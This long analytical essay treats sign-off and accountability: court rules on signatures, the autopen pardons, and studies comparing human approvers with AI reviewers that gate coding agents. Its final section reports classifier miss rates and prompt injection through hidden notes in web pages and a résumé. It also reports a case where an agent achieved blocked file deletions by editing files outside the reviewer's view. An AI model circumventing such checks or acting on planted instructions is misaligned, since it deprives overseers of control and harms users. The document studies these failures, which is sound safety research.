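American federal courts require more of the lawyer who signs a document. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper filed on behalf of a client. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that the paper's factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to have it after further investigation.

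In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a trial judge had imposed a $100,000 penalty, part of it on the law firm, because lawyers had pursued a baseless allegation of forgery without investigating it properly. The Supreme Court held that the rule, as it then stood, allowed a penalty only against the individual lawyer who had signed. Justice Scalia's majority opinion described the signer's responsibility as personal and non-delegable. A signer could not rely on a trusted subordinate or partner to decide that the paper was sound, because the signature meant that the signer had applied their own judgement to it.

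Since the rule changed in 1993, a law firm must ordinarily share responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers. The lawyer who signs a paper still has the same duty, and so may not sign it unread even if the firm pays any fine.

Rule 11 allows signers to delegate research. Junior lawyers and paralegals have always found cases and drafted arguments, and the committee that revised the rule in 1983 listed reliance on another lawyer as a factor in whether an inquiry was reasonable. But the signer must either make the inquiry or verify that someone else has made it adequately, and recent cases involving AI show the consequences of doing neither.

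In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a family was suing over a fire they blamed on a hoverboard. Their lawyers filed a motion in federal court in Wyoming that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had asked the firm's own AI tool to add supporting case law and had not checked the results. Two others had not read the motion, although it carried their electronic signatures. The judge fined the lawyer who had used the tool $3,000 and removed him from the case. The other two were fined $1,000 each. They had relied on a human colleague, so their breach would have been the same if he had invented the cases himself.

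A federal judge in Kansas reached a similar result in February 2026 in *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, a patent case. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to help draft briefs that contained invented quotations and citations. The judge fined that lawyer $5,000, two colleagues who had signed without checking the citations $3,000 each, and the team's local lawyer $1,000. Neither judge penalised anyone merely for using AI. The lawyers could have avoided the fines by looking up the cases, which takes minutes.

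English and American law differ most over routine claims. Suppose a firm issues 1,000 simple debt claims a month. After *Mazur*, an English solicitor might design the process, check a sample of 50 claims and leave the rest to clerks. A lawyer in an American federal court would have to sign all 1,000 complaints and answer for the inquiry behind each. At five minutes each, that would take 83 hours, or about half of one lawyer's working month. The temptation to sign without reading predates AI agents. In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a debt-collection firm in Georgia, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. That is around 260 each working day, or less than two minutes per lawsuit.

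The gap is much smaller for citations. English lawyers must also verify the authorities they put before a court. The SRA's *Misuse of AI*, a warning notice dated 17 August 2026, discusses the 2025 *Ayinde* judgment, which dealt with false citations in two cases. In the first, the solicitor and barrister faced an application to make them pay wasted costs, and the court referred them to their regulators. The notice warns that supervisors may also be in breach if they fail to review a junior colleague's work adequately. The Law Gazette reports that the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, some about citations.

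### Whether an AI system can be a delegate

All of these rules developed for delegation to people. A law firm can train a clerk and dismiss a careless one, and a school can sue a negligent swimming contractor to recover what it had to pay an injured pupil. Nobody can discipline or sue an AI system, so it is unclear whether an organisation may delegate work to one simply because the law allows it to delegate that work to a person.

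One answer is that the nature of the delegate makes no difference. In *Mazur*, the court asked whether the solicitor had kept responsibility, and the clerk's qualifications did not matter to that question. Software may even be an easier case. A clerk might take over a client's case and run it independently, which the criminal offence is meant to deter, but software can't take over legal responsibility because it is not a person. The SRA's warning notice states that AI "has no separate legal personality" and that solicitors remain accountable however they prepared the work. On this view the AI agent is a tool, like the online system through which Middleton submitted the claim, and whatever the solicitor does with it is the solicitor's own act.

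Supporters of this answer can also point out that training and discipline are not the only ways to get careful work. A firm can test an AI agent on a thousand old files before giving it a live one, which is more testing than any clerk would accept. It can also log everything the agent does and withdraw its access immediately. Nor do training and discipline always work, since the paralegals with the outdated template could be trained and could have lost their jobs, but still gave wrong advice for five years.

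The opposing answer is that the law tolerates delegation partly because human delegates have duties of their own. The SRA can make rules that bind a firm's unqualified employees. A clerk who starts to determine strategy risks prosecution, and so has a personal reason to stop and ask. With an AI agent, only the supervisor is under legal pressure, and that supervisor may be responsible for far more work than any supervisor of people. The SRA tells firms to consider how many people each supervisor can oversee. Read literally, this doesn't cover an AI agent, even one that does the work of fifty paralegals, because an agent isn't a person.

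Lord Sumption's fifth feature in *Woodland* is that the third party was negligent, and software can't be negligent in law because it owes nobody a duty. If a hospital's AI agent gives a patient too much insulin, the patient might have to prove that the hospital chose, tested or monitored the system carelessly. Under *Woodland*, a patient harmed by a contractor's negligence doesn't have to prove the hospital was careless. A court could close this gap by treating the dose as the hospital's own act and asking whether a careful nurse would have given it. That seems the better solution, since otherwise a hospital could reduce its liability by replacing contractors with software. But it would extend the rule beyond what the Supreme Court has decided.

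The *Carltona* principle fits AI systems worst. It is justified on the grounds that officials work under a minister's authority and that the minister can assign more important matters to more senior officials, but an AI system holds no rank in a department. Legislatures that wanted computers to make decisions have tended to provide for it expressly, as Australia did for social security. In the 2018 tax case *Pintarich*, an Australian court also raised a more basic doubt about whether a computer's output is a decision at all.

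The tool argument is therefore convincing for duties that only assign liability. A hospital or law firm that must pay for mistakes however they arise has a reason to choose its software carefully, and its patients and clients still have somebody to sue. The argument is much weaker where a rule reserves the decision to a particular person. If a statute requires the Secretary of State's own judgement, calling the software the Secretary of State's tool doesn't help, because a tool that makes the decision replaces that judgement. Arizona's rule for insurers also reserves the decision to a particular person, so a medical director may let software collect the records and draft the letter but not make the decision to deny.

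Rules about checking are the hardest to classify. The SRA wants AI output to receive "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". For a contested brief, that surely means a lawyer reads it and confirms the citations. For 1,000 routine debt claims, "appropriate" might allow sampling, as it does when clerks do the work, or it might require a person to look at every claim. *Mazur* doesn't settle this, because the court considered only work done by humans. A cautious firm could have a paralegal read each claim before the agent files it and a solicitor sample the results. This would cost more than sampling alone but much less than having a solicitor read everything.

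Companies that write their own rules can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating which of the four things the approver may hand over. A policy might allow software to check invoices and release payments, require the finance manager to decide personally whether to pay a new supplier, and hold the manager responsible for both. A deputy or a software vendor could then tell from the policy what the manager must do personally.

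## What makes a sign-off the signer's own

If a policy requires the finance manager to decide personally whether to pay each new supplier, the company needs some way to tell whether the manager did. Usually it has only a log entry with a name, a time and the word "approved". Courts have dealt with such marks for centuries, and they generally require the signer to intend to adopt the document, but not to read it.

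### Signature intent

In the United States, the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (ESIGN) and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA) define an electronic signature in almost the same words. UETA is a model law that every state except New York has enacted. Under both definitions, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that is attached to or logically associated with a record and that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A typed name or a click on "approve" can qualify. The intent to sign is the intent to adopt or authenticate a document, and it distinguishes a signature from a name that merely appears on the page.

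The signer doesn't have to make the mark personally. The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) treat a purchase order as a person's own act if that person types their name on it, an authorized employee does, or the person's computer issues the order automatically in response to stock levels.

Two English cases show how much the signer's intention matters when software adds the name. In *Mehta v Pereira Fernandes* (2006), a supplier was trying to wind up a company over an unpaid debt. The supplier's solicitors received an email offering a personal guarantee from Mehta, one of the company's directors. The Statute of Frauds of 1677 requires a guarantee to be signed. Nobody had typed a name at the end of the email, but software had inserted Mehta's email address in the header. The judge held that this was not a signature, because nothing suggested that Mehta meant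 the address to authenticate the offer.

*Neocleous v Rees* (2019) reached the opposite result. Solicitors had settled a land dispute by email, and one solicitor's message ended with an automatic footer giving the solicitor's name, job and contact details. The judge accepted the footer as a signature because somebody had set it up on purpose, and the solicitor knew the software would add it and had typed "many thanks" just above it. An approver's name that a workflow tool adds to every entry without the approver's knowledge is more like Mehta's header.

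The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in its 2019 report *Electronic Execution of Documents* that an electronic signature is valid if the signer intends to authenticate the document and the parties observe any other formalities, such as having a witness. English courts judge that intention by how the mark would look to a reasonable observer, so a director who clicks "I agree" without paying attention has still signed.

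Signers are also usually bound by documents they didn't read. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner bought a cigarette machine that didn't work properly. She lost her claim against the seller because the small print of the order form she had signed excluded it, even though she hadn't read that part.

In *Goodman v J Eban* (1954), a solicitor had signed a bill with a rubber stamp, and two of the three judges accepted the stamp. Lord Justice Denning dissented because a handwritten signature indicates that the solicitor gave the bill personal attention, whereas anyone can use a stamp. People who write approval policies often want the same personal attention, but signature law alone won't ensure it.

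### Signatures and seals in the EU

European law distinguishes more sharply between people and organisations. Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a human being can create an electronic signature. A company creates an electronic seal instead, which shows that a document came from the company and that nobody has altered it since.

The regulation also requires that the signer of an "advanced" signature be able to keep the signing key under their "sole control". The key for an advanced seal only has to be under the organisation's control, so a company's server can seal thousands of invoices overnight. If the finance manager lends a signing key to a script that other staff can run, it is doubtful whether the resulting signatures meet the sole-control requirement.

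Seals give companies an honest way to record automated approvals. If an AI reviewer clears the 40,000-euro invoice, the payment system can attach the company's seal to the result. Anyone who checks it later will see that the approval came from the company's system, not the manager. The seal wouldn't satisfy a policy that requires the manager's approval, but it wouldn't hide the breach. ESIGN and UETA don't distinguish a company's signature from an individual's, because both define a "person" to include a company.

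### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Section 14 of UETA goes further. It lets two parties' "electronic agents", programs that act without review by an individual, form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". If the purchasing agent orders 200 chairs from a supplier's system at three in the morning, the company generally has to pay for them. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. ESIGN has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

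This can have harsh results. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were an obvious mistake, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke its contract with B2C2. Because the program had no knowledge of its own, the majority decided whether B2C2 had known of the mistake by considering what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the software and the trades.

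Software can commit a company to buy chairs, so an AI reviewer's approval of the invoice may be enough for the supplier. But under the company's policy, the approval also records that the finance manager considered the payment.

A contract creates an obligation, which the law can impose on a company regardless of what anyone there was thinking. But a statement that someone has read or judged something is true only if they did, and no rule of attribution can change that. Legislators can treat a computer's decision as an official's own, as Australia's did for benefits, but this only gives the decision legal force and does not mean the official considered it.

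Under Rule 11, a signature on a court filing certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry. In *Andre v. Warden, FCI Danbury*, where a prisoner had relied heavily on AI to draft motions, federal judge Vernon D. Oliver quoted another court's statement that a signature "certifies human diligence, not mechanical output". The bank employees who robo-signed American mortgage papers intended to sign them, but they often knew nothing about the loans.

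### The autopen dispute

President Joe Biden's pardons issued by autopen raise the same issue in politics. The leading legal analysis is *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It concludes that a president who has decided to approve a bill may direct a subordinate to affix the signature, for instance by autopen. The president doesn't have to be in the room, but may not delegate the decision, which an earlier attorney general had compared to a senator's vote.

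The opinion traces this distinction through much older cases. In 1824 the attorney general allowed a Treasury secretary who was too ill to write to sign with a stamp. In 1917 the department let the Farm Loan Commissioner have a signature engraved on bonds, as long as each signature was the commissioner's "own conscious and deliberate act" and the commissioner had made sure the certificate on the bond was true. In 1954 it suggested that a president could sign one memorandum directing that a facsimile signature go on the commissions of a group of officials, each identified by name. President Obama later relied on the 2005 opinion to approve a bill while abroad, a plan that the legal blog post *What Does “Sign” Mean?* discussed at the time.

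Biden's aides used the autopen for many grants of clemency near the end of his term, including pardons for Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, and members of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. In March 2025 President Trump declared the committee members' pardons void, claiming they were "not explained to, or approved by, Biden" (Axios, *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"*, 2025). Later that year, Trump purported to cancel everything "not directly signed" by Biden (Shutt, *Trump social media post claims to void Biden orders*).

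Trump's side has used at least three arguments of varying strength. One, that a president must sign by hand, is very weak because the Constitution doesn't require a president to sign a pardon at all, according to legal experts who spoke to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

A second argument is that aides used the autopen without Biden's authority. If they did, the pardons were never Biden's, and the 2005 opinion would offer no defence. But Biden told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made the decisions. The Dallas Express relays reports of an email that Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, sent at 10:31 p.m. on 19 January 2025. It reportedly began "I approve the use of the autopen" and covered a list of pardons that included Fauci's. The *Times* reported that aides wrote up the list after meeting with Biden that evening. The email is consistent with Biden having made the decision,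 but the approval it records is Zients's.

The third is that Biden was no longer capable of deciding. Trump's memorandum, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Trump Flails to Take Down Biden Over Autopen Pardons*, refers to "his cognitive decline". A report carried by TribLive calls the theory that Biden lacked the mental capacity to consent unsubstantiated. If the theory were true, a signature in Biden's own hand would be just as worthless, so the autopen would be irrelevant.

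The large group commutations are a harder case. The *Times* reported that Biden settled the criteria for these and did not approve every name, which departs from the named list that the department recommended in 1954. But presidents can pardon people by category, as President Carter did in 1977 when he pardoned Vietnam draft evaders without listing them. A president who sets precise criteria and leaves staff to find the people who meet them has arguably still made the decision, but if the staff have to use judgement about who qualifies, part of the decision is theirs. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports that Justice Department officials had to interpret and correct some grants, which suggests that the documents didn't always make clear what Biden had decided.

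Biden's defenders also argue that a later president can't undo a pardon. Axios' *What to know about Trump's claims that he can undo Biden's autopen* (2025) reports that the Constitution gives a president no such power. This is a good argument if Biden granted the pardons, but Trump's supporters claim he never granted some of them.

News reports conflict on whether the criminal investigation into Biden's autopen use is still open. In March 2026, CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cited a source who said federal prosecutors had dropped it because they couldn't find a legal basis for going further. But a senior official told CNN reporters Rabinowitz and Reid that the Justice Department was still investigating whether aides had used the autopen for actions Biden hadn't authorised.

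On 29 July 2026 Fauci refused to answer questions at a Senate hearing, invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination more than 100 times. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, argued that Fauci would have no right to refuse if Biden's pardon of him were valid. The committee's *Chairman Comer Statement on Dr. Fauci Pleading the Fifth* (2026) calls for treating actions "taken without clear authorization" as void. Trump was milder that day, saying "he was pardoned by Biden and I respect that", although he mentioned the autopen as the one possible doubt (Bryant, 2026, *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon*). News coverage up to August 2026 reports no court ruling voiding any of the pardons because of the autopen.

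### The letter that decided nothing

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled on the effect of a document announcing a decision that nobody had made. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer with authority to do so, spoke to both of them and meant to agree only that Pintarich could pay the tax by the end of January 2015 while the office considered the interest.

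To confirm this, Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer produced a letter accepting A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" including interest, and the office sent it without Celantano reading it. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant Pintarich would owe nothing more. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on time. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

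Pintarich argued that the office had already cancelled nearly all of it in the letter and couldn't decide again. By two to one, the court disagreed. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest needs two elements:

- a mental process of reaching a conclusion;
- an objective manifestation of that conclusion.

The letter would have been a manifestation of a conclusion, but Celantano hadn't reached one about the interest. He had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, which was a separate matter, and wrongly believed that waiving so much interest needed a more senior officer's approval. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less dependable, but thought such cases would be rare.

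Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. By that test, Pintarich should have won. Celantano was doing his assigned job, with authority, and had deliberately produced the letter. Kerr compared this to dictating a letter and then signing a mistyped version without checking it, and thought officials shouldn't be able to disown a letter by pointing to what they were privately thinking. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare as governments automated more of their work, and thought the law's idea of a decision had to include decisions made without human thought.

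The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity and cites a journalist's list of 29 provisions that already let computers make decisions for Australian agencies. In those areas Parliament has expressly removed the need for a human to reach a conclusion, which it had not done for the letter to Pintarich.

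The majority was probably right that nobody had decided to cancel the interest, but Kerr was probably right that the tax office should have had to honour the letter. Both can be right if the law can hold an agency to a decision it never made. One way is estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Pintarich's lawyers raised estoppel too late for the court to consider it.

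The same separation would help in the purchasing example. Suppose the manager clicks "approve" without looking, and the supplier ships the next batch of goods after being told the invoice is approved. The supplier has a strong claim to rely on the approval, but an auditor who asks whether the manager considered the payment should still be told that the manager did not.

### Five elements of a genuine sign-off

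No court applies a single test to every kind of approval, but these cases suggest one for duties that require a person's own judgement. A sign-off is the signer's own if it has five elements:

- **Identity.** The sign-off comes from the person whose name is on it.
- **Authority.** That person has the power to give it at the time.
- **Knowledge of the content.** The person knows enough about the proposed action to judge what the duty asks them to judge.
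- **A decision.** The person reaches a conclusion on that matter and is free to refuse.
- **An act expressing it.** The person makes a mark, or directs someone else to make it, to express that conclusion.

Celantano met the first two elements but did not know what the letter contained or decide about the interest. Mehta's email address did not meet the last element, whatever Mehta had decided about the guarantee. The café owner in *L'Estrange* did not know what was in the small print but was still bound by it, because contract law does not require a signer to know the terms. A duty that exists only to make someone answerable might not require knowledge either.

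Knowledge is the hardest element to define. A manager who knows the supplier, the amount, the purpose and whether the records match probably knows enough, even if this comes from an assistant's note or an AI system's summary. Requiring ministers and finance managers to read every line would leave them time for little else. But the summary has to include the most important facts. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), Australia's High Court held a minister's decision invalid because officials had left an important fact out of the briefing. The minister had read the briefing but hadn't considered something the law required. A manager's approval has a similar defect if the purchasing agent's summary omits the fact that the supplier changed its bank account yesterday, even if the manager read the summary carefully.

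Applied to the five ways of approving the invoice, the test gives these results:

| How the payment gets through | Identity | Authority | Knowledge | Decision | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager checks the invoice and approves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The manager clicks without reading | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only in form |
| An allow-rule approves it | No | Depends on who wrote the rule | Of the rule at most | On the rule at most | No |
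| An AI reviewer approves it | No | No | Not the manager's | Not the manager's | No |
| A standing approval covers it | Yes | If the policy permits it | Of the class of payments | On the class of payments | Yes, in advance |

A manager who clicks without reading can claim, with some justification, to have decided to trust the purchasing agent, especially if the agent has a good record. But the policy requires a decision about the supplier, and this one is about the agent, just as Celantano's was about the time to pay. A manager who wants to rely on the agent's record can do so openly with a standing approval.

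Whether the script that logs in as the manager produces a valid sign-off depends on who set it up. If colleagues did so with a borrowed password, the sign-off fails on identity alone. If the manager wrote the script, UETA's comments suggest that its marks could count as the manager's own valid signatures, even on invoices the manager never considered. The manager would in effect have given a standing approval with no limits, but the records would show a series of fresh decisions.

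The AI reviewer fails for a different reason. It may examine the invoice more thoroughly than the manager would, but the manager doesn't learn what it found unless someone passes the findings on. If the manager reads the reviewer's report before deciding, all five elements can be present.

### When a standing approval lapses

A standing approval meets the tests of identity and expression when the manager signs it, and the test of authority if the policy allows approval in advance. Whether it meets the tests of knowledge and decision depends on how the manager defines the class of payments it covers. If the approval lists twelve suppliers and a ceiling for each, the manager has considered every supplier, much as the Farm Loan Commissioner's approval covered bonds identified by number. If it covers "any supplier that the procurement team has vetted", the team can add suppliers the manager has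 never heard of. The manager has approved the vetting process and left the choice of supplier to the team. That may be sensible, but it doesn't meet a policy that requires the manager's own decision on each new supplier.

The approval ends on its expiry date, when the agent reaches any overall spending limit, or when the manager withdraws it. It should also end when the manager loses the authority to give it, for example by changing jobs, because the agent would otherwise keep paying invoices under the approval of someone who can no longer approve them. The exception is when the policy treats approvals as coming from the position rather than the person who holds it. Payments made before the approval ends are unaffected.

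A change of circumstances can end an approval early. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a human agent loses authority once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An employee who hears that police have raided a supplier's offices knows to stop paying and ask the manager. An AI agent might work this out too, but it's safer for the manager to state in the approval which events suspend it, such as new bank details, a sharp rise in price or a pause in the vetting of suppliers. The list should also include replacing the agent's underlying model, because the manager based the approval on the old model's record.

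Suppose the manager signs a standing approval in January that covers the new supplier by name until the end of the year, then moves to another company in October. The agent can pay the 40,000-euro invoice if it arrives in September, but if it arrives in November, the agent should hold it until the manager's successor approves the payment or renews the standing approval.

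## Whether people or AI reviewers catch harmful actions

A finance manager can read an invoice, understand it and decide to pay it, and the invoice may still be fraudulent. The sign-off satisfies a duty that requires the manager's own judgement. But if the duty exists to stop bad payments, the test is how many the sign-off stops. The makers of AI reviewers say their software stops far more harmful actions than people do. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, and Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026.

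### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The displayed command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of its classifier, the AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, on the same commands.

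Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

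A cautious company might require both approvals, so that either the person or the classifier can block a command. In the experiment, this would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The human check would have caught one more command in every 175 sessions and required people to answer every prompt.

The two checks also don't fail independently. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, but nearly 15% of the ones it caught. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, people should have caught about 16 of the 116. The shortfall is probably too large to be chance, and one likely reason is that some dangerous commands are hard for both people and the classifier to recognize. But even if people had caught 16, the combined rate would have risen only to about 90.5%. The human check adds little mainly because the testers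 caught few commands of any kind.

Who makes the final decision matters much more. If a person could override the classifier, and approved the commands it blocked as readily as the testers approved theirs, the company would stop only the 137 commands that both caught, or 13%. That is slightly fewer than people alone would stop. People would probably check a command more carefully if the classifier had flagged it, but the experiment did not test that.

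Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue in people who oversee agents, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

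### What the testers had at stake

The testers could reasonably assume that nothing in their artificial environment mattered, so they may have been less careful than a developer who could lose weeks of work, and perhaps a job, by approving the deletion of a company's database. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than a developer working alone. It's hard to say which effect was stronger.

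The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a useless reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, from March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, which partly addresses this problem. There is no matching figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands.

Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the test. If the planted commands resembled the ones its engineers had used to develop the classifier, the result would overstate how well the classifier works. But real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier's result. That seems unlikely for developers who approve prompts out of habit, though an engineer who reads each command and knows the system well might manage it.

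### Approval rates and harm in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which suggests that many users approve by reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

A high approval rate can also be correct. If 97% of the prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly attentive developer will approve 97% of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI reviewer, Auto-review, approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it in the company's own traffic. This doesn't show that it failed to examine them. The 39% figure for plans is also ambiguous, because people may reject a plan when they want a different design. It shows that they read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they notice dangerous ones.

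Users' settings are better evidence that people are tired of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules are almost as broad, such as allowing every Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

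*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. This is a problem for any tool that offers to turn repeated approvals into a permanent allow-rule, since the user may only have wanted the prompts to stop. The study also asks for tools that make consequences and reversibility clearer.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. The model graded how severe the harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

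These percentages describe flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. For example, 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions could each include three with serious accidents, making the two modes equally safe. If the safety systems flagged 48 manual sessions and 125 auto-mode sessions, including all six with accidents, the accident rates among flagged sessions would be about 6.3% and 2.4%. Developers may also choose different modes for different work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence.

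### How often AI reviewers miss

An AI reviewer's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Nearly all the published figures come from the reviewers' makers. The main exception is a stress test of auto mode by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the possible damage or the risk was not. While working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

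| Source of the test | Harmful actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | 11.0% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented attacks by instructions hidden in content | 0.7% |
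| Ji and colleagues | Harmful actions arising from ambiguous requests | 81.0% |

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Each case was collected because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had noticed all of them, including those the classifier missed. The set therefore can't be used to compare the classifier with people, but it does show that people sometimes object to actions the classifier would allow.

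OpenAI's figures come from invented cases and include no comparison with human reviewers. The very low miss rate for hidden instructions covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data. They add that Auto-review mostly allowed these attacks because the damage was minor, and that their researchers often agreed. In another test, Auto-review blocked at least one action in 96.1% of difficult cases.

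Ji and colleagues say their 81.0% reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review. For instance, when the agent lacked the usual command for cleaning up old files, it often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

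Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked it with invented cases over two weeks. After Anthropic's engineers made changes, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But Apollo's attacks were malicious, while Ji and colleagues found the weakness in ordinary requests that left something unsaid, the kind developers write all the time.

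A third outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, provides only limited evidence about reviewers. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in web pages and other content that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so nearly all of Claude's resistance came from the agents themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without any restrictions, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review and the sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. Together, Auto-review and the sandbox stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

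### People who oversee agents

Independent studies also find that people miss a great deal, although none repeats Anthropic's experiment. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Of those who saw only an ordinary notice that the agent might make mistakes, 8.6% reported anything unusual, even with "unsure" counted as a yes. Only 2.7% could describe what was wrong.

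Programmers did better in a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), but still missed most of the hidden defects. Thirty-six people worked on small Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only the basics. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

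That finding is a problem for any company that asks approvers whether they have checked properly, because most of those who had missed something would sincerely answer yes. Self-described advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though the exact rates are unreliable because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

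The best human result comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study put 113 people from outside the software industry in charge of an agent during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

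That is more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Yan's participants answered 18 questions rather than 50 or more, and each question described the action in plain language. They also seem to have thought about the consequences. In this group, 88% let the agent make an unrequested but fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant who let the agent buy a $25 lounge pass may have liked the idea.

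### What improves attention

Yan's study offers little support for the idea that people catch more harmful actions when they get fewer prompts. In a second group, a model approved the harmless-looking actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven that overstepped. People in this group answered 10 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked 53.9% of the overstepping actions, slightly less than the first group. They approved the other 46% even though the model had referred all of them, which shows the weakness of letting a person override a reviewer. However, the prompts did not tell participants that the model had singled these actions out, and a warning might have changed their answers.

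A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of overstepping actions. Most of their rules were "ask", so they still had to decide later, and they approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Yan could not determine why this group was more lenient. Its members felt as much in control as the other participants did.

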